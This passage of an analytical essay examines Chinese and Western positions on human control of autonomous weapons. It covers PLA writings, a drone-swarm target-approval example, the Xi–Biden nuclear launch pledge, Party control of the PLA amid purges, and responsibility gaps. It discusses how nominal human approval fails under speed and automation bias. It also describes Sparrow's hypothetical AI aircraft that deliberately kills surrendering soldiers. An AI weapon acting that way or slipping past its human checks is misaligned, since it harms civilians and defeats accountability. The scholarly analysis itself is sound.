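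The comparison is helpful but limited, because courts use these tests to decide whether a state is legally responsible for what a group did, not whether it controlled the group well. A government can have overall control of a militia that massacres a village, and a commander could have overall control of drones that do the same.

### What PLA writers would leave to machines

Most of the PLA writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study of intelligentized warfare expect people to remain in command at the strategic level, where they draw up plans and decide when to begin combat and when to disengage. A minority expect machines to replace people completely as war becomes too fast and complicated for the human brain. One of them cites AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a sign that AI will take people out of the loop.

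Writers agree less about tactics. One article appears to argue for human control at every stage, from observing the enemy to acting. Another author wants commanders at all levels to make decisions personally, and calls total autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race". Two writers would allow more autonomy, with people choosing targets and assigning missions and the weapons then carrying out reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment by themselves. Another article limits the human role to supplying software and data and setting goals.

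Pollpeter and Kerrigan write in their summary that most of the PLA writers they reviewed expect only limited human control at tactical levels. The articles they describe in detail are more divided, so it is safer to say that PLA writers agree about human control at the strategic level but not at the tactical level. None of the articles is more recent than 2020, and most come from newspapers that rarely examine technical questions.

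The phrase "human control" can leave unclear what people would actually do. Wang and Zuo wrote in PLA Daily in June 2020 that human control of AI is "an intrinsic requirement of the ethics of war". In the same article, they seem to give people no direct part in the fighting. People would make the weapons, plan operations and devise tactics, and the machines would do the rest. These positions may be consistent, because someone who sets limits before launch has a kind of control. But a reader who saw only the sentence about ethics would probably imagine a person approving each shot.

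Many of the writers have military reasons for keeping people in charge. They think people are more creative than machines, better at deceiving an enemy and better at finding the weak points of enemy AI. Some add the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are always the decisive factor in war. The argument from creativity would weaken if machines became better at tactics. It also applies far more to planning a campaign than to choosing which of two lorries to attack, so it gives the PLA little reason to keep an operator who only approves targets. The ethical argument is a reason to keep that operator even if machines are better at tactics.

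When Liang and Hong debated unmanned forces in PLA Daily in March 2021, Liang was predicting who will do the fighting, while Hong was arguing that humans should keep the "right to fire". Both could be right in a war between remotely piloted aircraft, where machines do the fighting but people decide when to shoot. Hong's phrase could mean that an operator approves each shot, or that a commander gives a missile battery permission to open fire and leaves the individual shots to its crew.

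Liang's side and Hong would disagree once machines fought faster than people could follow. Liang's side could then keep a human right to fire only by applying it to the launch instead of each shot. Hong would have to accept that weaker right or ask the PLA to fight more slowly than its enemy. Lim's keyword counts show that when PLA Daily defends human command, it usually appeals to commanders and the chain of command. The human in these texts is therefore often a senior officer, who would still make the decision if it moved to the launch.

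### A swarm with forty targets

If a swarm of drones proposes 40 targets in a minute and its one operator needs 15 seconds to examine each, she can examine only four in that time. Whether she controls the swarm depends on what happens to the other 36.

In the first version, the drones attack only targets the operator has approved. She would need ten minutes to get through the list. By then, many of the vehicles would have moved and the swarm would have proposed hundreds more targets. Her army could keep up by employing ten operators, or accept that the swarm will attack four targets a minute.

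In the second version, she approves the whole list with one click, which gives her an average of a second and a half per target. In the third, the drones attack everything on the list unless she stops them.

Suppose that one proposal in 20 is wrong, and that she picks four targets a minute at random and judges each one correctly. In five minutes the swarm will propose 200 targets, of which ten will be wrong, and she will examine 20 and catch one error. If she approves the rest, or lets the drones attack them, the other nine mistaken attacks will go ahead. She would do better if the software showed her the targets it rated least certain, but that wouldn't help her catch errors it had rated as highly certain.

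The table applies the main texts to the three versions. Their authors haven't ruled on any case like this.

| Text | Unexamined targets wait | She approves the whole list | The swarm attacks unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, American list | Yes, if 15 seconds is enough | Only if the decision to launch was well informed | Only if the decision to launch was well informed |
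| Meaningful human control, Chinese list | Yes | Yes, formally | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | If the Pentagon finds it appropriate | If the Pentagon finds it appropriate |
| China's 2022 paper | Yes | Yes, if people can suspend it at any time | Yes, if people can suspend it at any time |
| Jiang, March 2026 | Yes | Doubtful, because AI "excessively" affects the decision | No, on a literal reading |
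| Meng, May 2026 | Yes | Yes, formally | Unclear |

All the texts would count the first version as control, though a hard-pressed army would be most tempted to abandon it. Only the Chinese list and Jiang's remark clearly rule out the third, but the list is unofficial and Jiang was speaking to reporters. China's most authoritative text would allow the swarm to attack by itself as long as it was reliable, complied with the law of war and had a working off switch.

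The second version is the hardest to deal with because it looks like human approval. Under the Chinese definition of meaningful human control, it is acceptable only because of a single click, even though the operator has looked properly at no more than four targets with or without the click. The American definition is better here because someone who glances at a target for a second and a half hasn't made an informed decision about it. Even when an operator has time, automation bias can lead her to approve what the machine proposes.

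The operator's click also affects how the Pentagon classifies the swarm, because its categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). As long as she must approve the list, however little of it she reads, the swarm isn't fully autonomous. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that leads from detecting a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. Weapons reviews would then cover the 40 proposals as well as the drones that act on them. But an army uses the same kind of software for many purposes, and if senior officials had to review every update, an update might no longer be useful by the time they finished.

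A better rule for the swarm would limit how fast it may propose targets, or how many it may attack for each operator on duty. None of the texts in the table contains such a limit. A general in a losing battle might ignore the limit, but inspectors could later check the swarm's records to see whether it was obeyed, which they can't do with a rule that relies on terms like "appropriate" or "primacy".

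### Nuclear weapons

China and the United States have come closest to a shared commitment on nuclear launch. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, calls this a valuable precedent because it shows that the two countries can agree on dangers to humanity's future despite their rivalry.

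An official who introduced an event at Brookings (2025) said that members of the unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua had found common ground on the principle before the presidents endorsed it. They may have helped bring about the agreement, though the two governments also had their own reasons for it. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission, so the promise required very little of either government.

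Xi and Biden's promise is clearer than the others partly because a nuclear launch is a single decision at the top of the state. Approving the shot and deciding to go to war are almost the same act, and no one has to review 40 targets a minute. But a leader may still depend heavily on a machine. For example, warning software might report 150 incoming missiles when the president has only ten minutes to respond. A human would make the decision, as promised, but would probably be wrong if the software was wrong.

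In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University similarly writes that the problem goes beyond "controlling the button", because AI is embedded at many points in the systems that inform and carry out a decision. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests going through those systems step by step to find where AI would be most dangerous.

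Sun and the American analyst Jacob Stokes both want more countries to join. Stokes (2025) notes that France and Britain have already issued similar statements. Russia is now the most important country on Sun's list of candidates that has not. Stokes also wants governments to work out how to implement and verify the promise. Verification will be difficult, because no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine its launch software. Sun would eventually extend the principle to other strategic weapons, but he accepts that the two sides would first have to define them.

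In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to launch an official dialogue on AI. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a resumption, since officials from the two countries had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024. The agreement gave the governments a place to negotiate but, as the Tsinghua authors describe it, added no new limits on weapons. Sun advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already share before attempting substantive military talks.

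Qi's more practical proposal for the dialogue is a channel through which each side could quickly tell the other whether a dangerous AI malfunction was real, whether it was spreading and whether someone had faked it. The two sides wouldn't use it to settle blame. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship because of a fault, Beijing could report when the fault began and what it had done to contain the fault. Its officers would still need to be able to find out what the drones were doing, and the report would be much more reassuring if they could also recall the other drones.

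## Whether Party rule over the army requires human commanders

The Communist Party's rule over the PLA probably requires people at the top of the chain of command, but not a person operating every weapon. Metcalf argues that a Party which demands absolute control of its army has a special reason to be wary of autonomous weapons. But a leader who distrusts his generals could see such weapons as a way to tighten his control, because a machine can't join a faction or refuse an order.

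### Metcalf's argument

Metcalf describes the PLA as "squaring the circle", because it wants the benefits of autonomy while the Party insists on absolute control. His argument is roughly:

1. The Party must control the PLA absolutely.
2. After an operator activates an autonomous weapon, it acts for a time without any person who is under Party discipline.
3. The Party doesn't control what the weapon does during that time.
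4. So the PLA must solve the control problem before it fields autonomous weapons.

He never states the third step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

He thinks Party rule delays autonomous weapons but doesn't rule them out. For now, he expects the PLA to use AI to improve its existing forces, though he has no doubt that it is also researching autonomous weapons. He would be surprised if it didn't field them once it had solved the control problem to its own satisfaction, whatever China says in public.

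### What absolute control means

Plenty of evidence shows that the Party puts control of the army first. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, finds that the need for a loyal military dominates China's defence policy. According to T2COM (2025), a US Army paper, commanders in the PLA's ground forces share responsibility with political officers, who keep operations in line with Party directives. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, notes that *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a book from the PLA's National Defense University, treats intelligentization as inseparable from the Party's guidance.

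But "absolute" control could mean that no part of the army may serve anyone except the Party, or that the Party must be able to direct everything each unit does. The Party has never had the second kind of control. A submarine captain on patrol may be out of contact for days, and an officer who fires a ballistic missile can't call it back.

If absolute control means loyalty, an autonomous weapon isn't an obvious threat, because it has no loyalties of its own. It might still do something nobody in the Party wanted, such as sinking a foreign ship during a crisis. But any government would fear that, so the risk gives the Party no special reason for caution.

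### Where the Party insists on a person

An autonomous weapon acts for a time without human input, but an officer under Party discipline still decides when and where to launch it. Metcalf writes that current PLA doctrine doesn't allow an operator to "relinquish" control of a weapon to AI, though he cites no document for this.

One Chinese experiment suggests that the Party is more concerned about AI taking command than about AI firing weapons. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen reports that engineers at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College built an "AI commander" that has supreme command in computer war games. They modelled it on human commanders, including their flaws, and confine it to the laboratory. Chen attributes the restriction to the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission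 may mobilise the PLA. He writes that drones and robotic dogs at the front are meanwhile getting more freedom to move and the power to fire.

Chen names no particular weapon. Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a promotional video in which a strike system from the Chinese arms maker Norinco does almost everything by itself but leaves the commands to fire to people. The company may have had military, legal or commercial reasons for this, so the video doesn't show that the Party requires human control of firing.

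The American analyst Larry Wortzel thinks China's policies contradict each other, according to The Washington Times (2025). Xi has agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, while PLA writers push for AI-enabled "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. But these policies are consistent if the Party's main concern is who can start or escalate a war. A machine that launched a nuclear missile would be making a decision that belongs to Xi, which is a more serious loss of Party control than a drone embarrassing its brigade by targeting the wrong lorry.

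### Whether the prediction can be tested

Metcalf doesn't explain what would count as solving the control problem. If the PLA fields an autonomous weapon, he can say the PLA must have solved the problem, and if it doesn't, he can say the PLA is still working on it. His prediction would be easier to test if he named the features the Party needs. For example, a drone might accept orders only from an authenticated military network and fly home if it lost contact. If the PLA bought large numbers of lethal drones without any such features, that would count against his argument.

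He also overstates the conflict with China's public declarations. China's 2022 paper for the CCW accepts highly autonomous weapons if people can suspend them and they meet its other conditions, so the PLA could field many such weapons without contradicting it.

Recent PLA literature gives little support to Metcalf's claim that reconciling autonomy with Party control is the PLA's "overriding challenge". Wang and colleagues found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or political instability in articles from January 2024 to July 2025. This is only weak evidence against Metcalf, because the study concentrated on strikes and logistics, where an author has less reason to raise such subjects. An author might also think it unwise to suggest in print that the Party could lose control of its weapons.

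### Machines that don't refuse

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the PLA's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. The Party sent in the army without him, and a military court later jailed him. If his army had consisted of autonomous vehicles that took orders directly from the leadership, his refusal would have made no difference.

This undermines the claim that the Party has less control over a weapon once no person is involved. The Party may control a machine better than it controls a general. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second most senior official, offered a similar hypothesis in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). He expected authoritarian governments that distrust their people to "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His evidence was a Soviet plan for a fully automated system to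 find and strike targets. One plan by another country is weak evidence for a general rule, and Work was also promoting an American programme built around AI. The Daily Herald quoted him on another occasion as saying that such weapons might appeal to these governments because they let a few leaders act alone.

Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) describes how this might work. An automated force would need fewer operators, and digital records would let their superiors watch them more closely. The government could gather them in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could guard many unarmed operators. Suppose a coast has 40 missile batteries, each with a commander and a political officer. Any of these 80 officers might hesitate to fire. If one control room ran all the batteries, the Party might have to watch only ten people.

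Some analysts think the PLA is moving in this direction. Mayer reads *Science of Military Strategy 2020* as treating AI as a way to speed up central decision-making, not to give junior officers more decisions. In *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) raises the possibility that the leadership might turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty if corruption continues among senior officers, though she does not report finding such a policy.

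Centralisation also has a military drawback. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the American think tank CSBA, says that intelligentization aims at highly centralised decision-making, which is therefore potentially vulnerable. If an enemy cut off the control room, all 40 batteries would stop firing unless they could fire without orders. The Party would have to choose between a force that stops working and one that fights without its direction. A loyal officer at each battery would be useful if contact were lost, because he could judge what the leadership would want.

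### The people behind the software

An automated force still depends on people the Party may distrust, because somebody has to write the software, supply it with information and act on its recommendations.

The Party's disciplinary cases show that the people who build weapons are a problem too. In autumn 2026 it expelled several defence industry executives along with 16 military figures, according to UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, which relays a report in The Japan Times. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) describes a system in which subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. A planning program that depends on their reports would have the same omissions. An operator who disagrees with an order could also delay it or misreport what the screen shows.

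Autonomous weapons could also make it easier to seize power, because they would obey anyone who had the codes. If officers commanded the 40 batteries, plotters would have to win over or replace dozens of them, but if the batteries were autonomous, plotters could take them all at once by capturing the control room.

These points show that the Party would still need people it could trust, but not that it would need as many. It could vet ten operators and a team of engineers more thoroughly than 80 officers along a coast. But each operator or engineer could do more damage than an officer. A corrupt battery commander might sell his fuel and disable one battery, while an engineer who faked a test result could leave a fault in all 40 batteries. Automation is therefore more attractive to a leader who fears that his officers will refuse orders than to one who fears a coup.

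### What PLA Daily tells the army

The Party hasn't told the army that machines will replace its commanders. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, selected roughly 57,000 articles for his keyword study from more than 145,000 that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026. He identified themes by searching the full texts for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility."

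| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Affirmations as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The newspaper has therefore repeated the message more often as its interest in AI has grown. But much of the increase comes from publishing more articles that link AI to command. Lim reports that these articles roughly tripled over the same period, so affirmations became only slightly more common among them. About 94 per cent of the AI articles in 2025 contain no explicit affirmation, though many of them probably don't discuss command at all.

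The keyword rules may also have counted some articles as affirming the commander's authority when they don't. Lim treats "human-in-the-loop" as affirming it, but PLA Daily has also used the phrase for a stage in which computers take over some of the commander's work. A keyword search can't reliably tell these uses apart, and Lim warns that his counts measure how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways, not what each article means.

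The official newspaper's articles don't show what officers privately believe, so Lim treats them as evidence that the institution has authorised this commitment for years, not that the commitment is sincere. That reading is reasonable, because if the leadership had wanted to prepare officers for machines that take final decisions, it could have let the newspaper publish articles saying so.

### The missing commanders

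Lim argues that Xi is removing the experienced commanders whom the PLA's own newspaper calls irreplaceable. On 24 January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. According to Lim, they were the last two at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six officers Xi appointed to the Commission in 2022 are no longer on it. Apart from Xi, the only member left is Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in the army's discipline system.

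Lim calls the purges and the turn to AI "two expressions of a single problem", that of how Xi can control an army whose competence he doubts. The purges reflect distrust of commanders, and the turn to AI reflects the hope that machines will make up for their absence.

Events since Lim wrote have supported part of his case. State media reported Zhang Youxia's formal removal from the Commission in late August, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). Lim had pointed out that Xi could refill the Commission at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee. The committee met in October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). But Zhang Shengmin and Xi remained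 the Commission's only members. Xi evidently finds the vacancies tolerable, as Lim had suggested. He may accept weaker forces in exchange for political reliability, or he may regard the Commission as largely ceremonial because authority runs through him and his staff.

The shortage is less severe further down the ranks. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that newly promoted full generals have taken charge of key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many other senior posts. Much of the experience was going to be lost anyway, because China last fought a major war in 1979 and Zhang Youxia is in his seventies.

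The contradiction Lim describes is weaker than it appears. His count shows that PLA Daily calls for a human to make the final decision and bear responsibility for it, and an inexperienced general can do both. The purges conflict more directly with the newspaper's claim that no machine can match human judgment, because a commander's judgment depends partly on experience. An army led by a novice might technically follow its doctrine while relying heavily on the software's suggestions.

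Lim doesn't claim to have proved that Xi's approach will fail. He says that the reasons for removing Zhang and Liu remain uncertain and that open sources can't show whether officers fail to see the dangers or can't publish them. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that Zhang Youxia was accused of disloyalty and forming factions. If those accusations explain his fall, Xi removed him because he feared a rival, and the removal doesn't show that Xi expects AI to do a general's job.

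### Software for officers whom the leaders doubt

Three CSET researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), drew on thousands of PLA procurement requests for their essay *China's AI Arsenal* (reposted by QOSHE). They write that China's political and military leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command", and think these leaders want decision-support systems partly out of fear that their commanders couldn't keep up in a fast-moving war. They add that the PLA may be tempted to use the software as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

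A procurement request shows what the army wants to buy but rarely the reason. American commanders want similar software for planning and targeting, and nobody takes this as evidence that the White House distrusts them. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, and write that the PLA might use advanced AI to address the shortcomings it sees in its commanders, a possibility they consider worth watching.

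Distrust of an officer's ability is also different from distrust of his loyalty. A program that predicts where an enemy fleet will go could help a loyal but inexperienced admiral, but a disloyal one could ignore its advice or use it for his own purposes. To control him, the Party would need software that monitored his orders or let Beijing bypass him. The CSET essay's case for decision-support systems rests mainly on doubts about officers' ability, while the best-known accusation in the purges concerns loyalty.

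The latest purges do not easily explain the demand, because the procurement requests in Bresnick and colleagues' companion report date from 2023 and 2024, before Zhang and Liu fell. Xi had called for intelligentization even earlier, in 2017. Earlier purges may have increased the leaders' interest, but the leaders would probably have wanted the software even with a full Commission.

Lim sees a conflict between what the PLA buys and what its newspaper, PLA Daily, says, because the paper gives almost no support to the idea that AI could replace commanders. But a commander who uses a decision-support system would formally keep the final authority that PLA Daily demands, even if he approved every plan the software proposed.

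### Civilian control in Western armies

Western governments also want armies that obey them, but they require the leaders themselves to answer to the law and an elected legislature, a requirement the Party doesn't accept. China's constitution makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission responsible to the National People's Congress, but the Party controls that congress. Western governments don't fully meet the requirement either. American presidents have ordered many strikes without asking Congress first, and a British prime minister can legally send troops to war without a vote in Parliament.

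Perfectly obedient machines would affect control of the military differently in China and the United States. Suppose a leader orders armed robots to clear protesters from a square. If the order really came from the Party leadership, the Party would want the robots to obey. In the United States, officers would have to refuse the order if it was clearly illegal, and Congress could later question them under oath. Replacing people with robots would remove those who might refuse and many of the witnesses, which could weaken civilian control in a democracy even if it reassured the Party.

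Such weapons appeal to Western governments too. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," Work said in the remarks the Daily Herald quoted, but he made an exception for tasks that are too fast for people, such as cyber and electronic warfare. The Pentagon's demand that AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" shows a similar wish for tools that don't refuse.

Duck of Minerva asks what would regulate the commands given to automated forces in a democracy, and mentions cryptography as one option. A weapon could require two people from separate institutions to enter digital keys before it launches. One key might belong to the commander and the other to an official who checks that the order is lawful. The Party could use the same method to preserve its own system by giving the second key to the political officer. In either case, the keys would control only the launch,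 and the weapon would still choose its own targets afterwards.

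## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, somebody has usually built, approved or launched it carelessly and can answer for that. A responsibility gap exists only if the death is wrongful and no person fairly deserves the blame. PLA writers tend to confuse this with the more ordinary problem of many people each being slightly to blame. PLA Daily proposes holding the human commander responsible, but that doesn't show that the commander deserves the blame.

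### Nobody to blame, or too many people

Suppose a tester skips the last trial, a manager signs the report unread, and an officer ignores a warning about fog. If the weapon then kills a farmer, each of them can blame the other two. This is diffusion of responsibility, and an army can reduce it by assigning each task to a named person and keeping records. Records don't close a responsibility gap, in which everyone did their job properly and the weapon still killed wrongly.

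In their PLA Daily essay on the "ethical black hole" (2020), Wu and Qiao write that investigators in a traditional war can trace blame to the person who operated the weapon. An intelligent weapon identifies and judges partly on its own, so a design flaw, a programming fault or an operator's mistake may make it "short-circuit". Designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors then have to share the responsibility. Wu and Qiao quote the psychologist Albert Bandura, who observed that when people each do a small part of a large job, they feel that their own part is harmless. Wu and Qiao argue that when enough people share the blame, nobody feels very guilty, however terrible the result.

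This is diffusion of responsibility, because five groups are to blame rather than none. Sharing the blame doesn't have to make anyone's share small. A designer who hid a known flaw is fully to blame for hiding it, however many other people made mistakes. Bandura's observation is about what people feel, and a court can still convict someone who feels innocent.

Wu and Qiao come closer to a true responsibility gap when they write that a war for which nobody ultimately answers has no justice. But their example is American drone strikes abroad, in which they say nearly a third of the dead were civilians and nobody answered for their deaths. They blame a gap in international law, yet people fired those missiles, and the law of war already prohibited attacks on civilians. If nobody answered for an unlawful strike, the American authorities had failed to hold anyone to account, and they could fail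 in the same way after an attack with rifles.

### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create a true gap comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine knows that they want to surrender, but calculates, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

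1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can typically be held justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, the candidates are its designers, the officer who sent it and the machine.
3. The designers don't deserve the blame unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they can't predict the choices of a machine that learns from experience.
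4. The officer doesn't deserve it, because his orders influence the machine's choice of target but don't determine it.
5. The machine can't take the blame, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
6. So armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow gives two reasons for requiring that a person be responsible. The first is that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The second is that courts can't prosecute war crimes without a defendant. He allows for accidents that are nobody's fault, as long as they are exceptions.

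This requirement is easy to doubt when the machines are safer than people. If robots would kill ten civilians in a war and soldiers would kill 100, Sparrow's principle could still forbid the robots. Ninety more civilians would then die so that someone could answer for the deaths. Sparrow could reply that soldiers behave better when they know they may face trial. That is a good reason to keep trials for soldiers, but it doesn't show that the robots would kill more people.

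The claim about the officer is also too hasty. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that he can't predict its targets can be held responsible for risking other people's lives. He may be guilty of recklessness even if he isn't guilty of murdering the prisoners. Sparrow accepts that an army could simply make the officer responsible for everything, but thinks this would punish the officer for things he couldn't control.

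Sparrow's conclusion applies to fewer weapons than his title suggests. He compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery. A gunner accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and his commander answers for the decision to fire. By this reasoning, a commander also answers for a loitering munition that dives on the wrong radar. Sparrow's responsibility gap would arise only with machines that have something like goals and reasons of their own.

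### Responsibility up the chain of command

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to answer fully for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. They point out that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is clearly responsible for the killings those children committed, as are the adult lieutenants who helped him. An adult who gives a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it is negligent, like a driving instructor who hands a learner the keys and walks away. On this view, the people who deployed a robot, usually senior officers and politicians, are responsible for its unjust killings.

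Kony is a poor model for most commanders, because he wanted the children to kill unjustly. The driving instructor is a better one, but he is negligent only if he knows the learner isn't ready. An officer who launches a weapon that has passed every reasonable test is like an instructor whose pupil crashes after passing the driving test.

Simpson and Müller deal with this case through what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system must meet under stated conditions. Their example is a bridge that is safe for vehicles of up to five tonnes. If it collapses under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder and probably the inspector are responsible. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame, because making it strong enough would have wasted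 money.

The same division could work for weapons, with the commander as the driver and the procurement office as the inspector. It would still leave a gap, though smaller than Sparrow's, in which people die and nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this gap if the army has set the tolerance level fairly, which depends partly on who bears the risk. Villagers near a battlefield bear much of it and never agreed to the weapon's use. A tolerance level is also harder to set for a weapon than for a bridge, because an enemy may look for the weapon's weaknesses and exploit them, for example by disguising rocket launchers as civilian lorries.

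Lawyers use "command responsibility" more narrowly. Under international criminal law, a commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A munition can't commit a crime, so a court would instead have to judge the commander on his own decision to launch.

### Whether adding a human closes the gap

In their 2021 article, Zhang and Yang treat the responsibility gap as one of three dilemmas, alongside recognising lawful targets and weighing collateral damage. They trace the gap to "the dehumanization of lethal decision-making", in Metcalf's translation. They conclude that the best weapon at present combines people and machines, because it keeps the "safety and stability of human judgment" along with the advantages of automation. A person who looks at the target may well notice a mistake, and can weigh a school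 against an ammunition store. But adding a person helps with responsibility only if they can make a real decision. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire, but if the icon is wrong, it's hard to say the mistake is his.

An army could even use such a combination to protect itself. If a junior operator must click before each attack, investigators will always have somebody to accuse and may never examine the office that bought faulty software. The words "at present" also make the recommendation temporary. If machines became better than people at telling soldiers from civilians, the case for adding a person would weaken, but the responsibility gap would remain.

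### What PLA Daily asks of the commander

The 2025 PLA Daily article that Lim cites says that only the commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. According to DT Next, a similar article in the newspaper on 31 December 2024 said AI's weaknesses include being unable to reflect on its actions or take responsibility for its decisions. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes the December article as saying that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", to preserve accountability, creativity and adaptability.

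As a moral argument, this resembles Sparrow's claim that a machine can't take the blame. That claim is plausible, but it doesn't show that the commander deserves the blame instead. Sparrow thinks that if the weapon were sufficiently advanced, neither the machine nor the commander would deserve it.

A legal argument needs a named offence and an account of what a prosecutor must prove. The passages that DT Next and The Star report contain neither. In 2019, the specialists at the Academy of Military Science listed accountability for mistaken attacks on civilian targets as a deficiency in military law, so at least some PLA researchers thought the law didn't yet provide an answer.

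The claim makes most sense as a rule of discipline, under which an officer can't excuse himself by blaming the software. Such a rule is useful because a commander who expects to answer for a weapon has a reason to ask how well it works. It also resembles a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does, even if he had no other connection with its actions. In PLA Daily's version, though, the institution makes that commitment for the commander.

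It is also unclear whom the commander would answer to. The Chinese word *zeren* covers both duty and blame, so an officer's "responsibility of war" may be mainly his duty to the Party to win. In that case, he might be punished for losing a bridge but not for killing civilians. Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin used accountability in a more humanitarian sense in March 2026. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, he said that giving algorithms power over life and death erodes "ethical restraints and accountability in wars". But he was criticising the United States, and he didn't say how a Chinese officer would answer for a mistake.

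### A civilian lorry

The Forge, a website of Australia's Defence Department, raises the question of who is responsible if an autonomous drone mistakes a civilian convoy for a military target. A more detailed version of the case shows where Chinese, American and British investigators could look.

A brigade sends a loitering munition to find rocket launchers along a mountain road. Two weeks earlier, the manufacturer updated the munition's software to recognise launchers under camouflage nets. The new software mistakes a lorry carrying pipes under a tarpaulin for a launcher. The operator has eight seconds to call off the munition before it kills the driver and his son.

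Investigators would first need to know whether the software made more errors than it should or the family was unlucky. Simpson and Müller make a related point about the malaria drug mefloquine. One patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug is worse than it should be, because that depends on how many other patients have them. Suppose the army had accepted one wrong target in 500 attacks and the update raised the rate to one in 50. The brigade couldn't detect the increase from a single strike, but an office that collected reports from every brigade could.

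China's Criminal Law has a chapter on offences by military personnel and a separate article on people who supply faulty weapons. American and British military law deal with carelessness more generally.

| Person | Possible fault | Chinese Criminal Law | American or British law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Skipped a required check | Breaking weapons rules and so causing a death (Article 436) | Dereliction of duty (US); negligent performance of duty (UK) |
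| Brigade commander | Ignored a notice about the update | Neglect of duty by a commander (Article 425) | As for the operator |
| Procurement officer | Accepted the update without a new test | Possibly neglect of duty, but Article 425 covers only commanders and personnel on duty | As for the operator |
| Manufacturer | Tested on too few civilian lorries | Negligently supplying substandard weapons (Article 370) | Fraud, if it concealed test results |

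China also punishes soldiers who cruelly injure innocent residents in a wartime area of operations. That offence would hardly cover an honest mistake, and Western war crimes law likewise deals mainly with intentional attacks on civilians.

The Chinese articles depend heavily on the PLA's own rules. An operator can break the rules on using a munition only if those rules specify what he must check, and a commander can neglect a notice only if someone was required to send it. Without a public PLA policy on such weapons, an outsider can list the possible charges but can't tell which would succeed.

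China, the United States and Britain all rely heavily on their armed forces to investigate themselves. The PLA's security departments investigate crimes within the forces, and military prosecutors and courts then handle the cases. Party investigators can also punish an officer without a trial. In the United States, a commander usually appoints an officer to find out what happened. British service police investigate suspected crimes, and a prosecuting authority outside the chain of command decides whether to bring charges.

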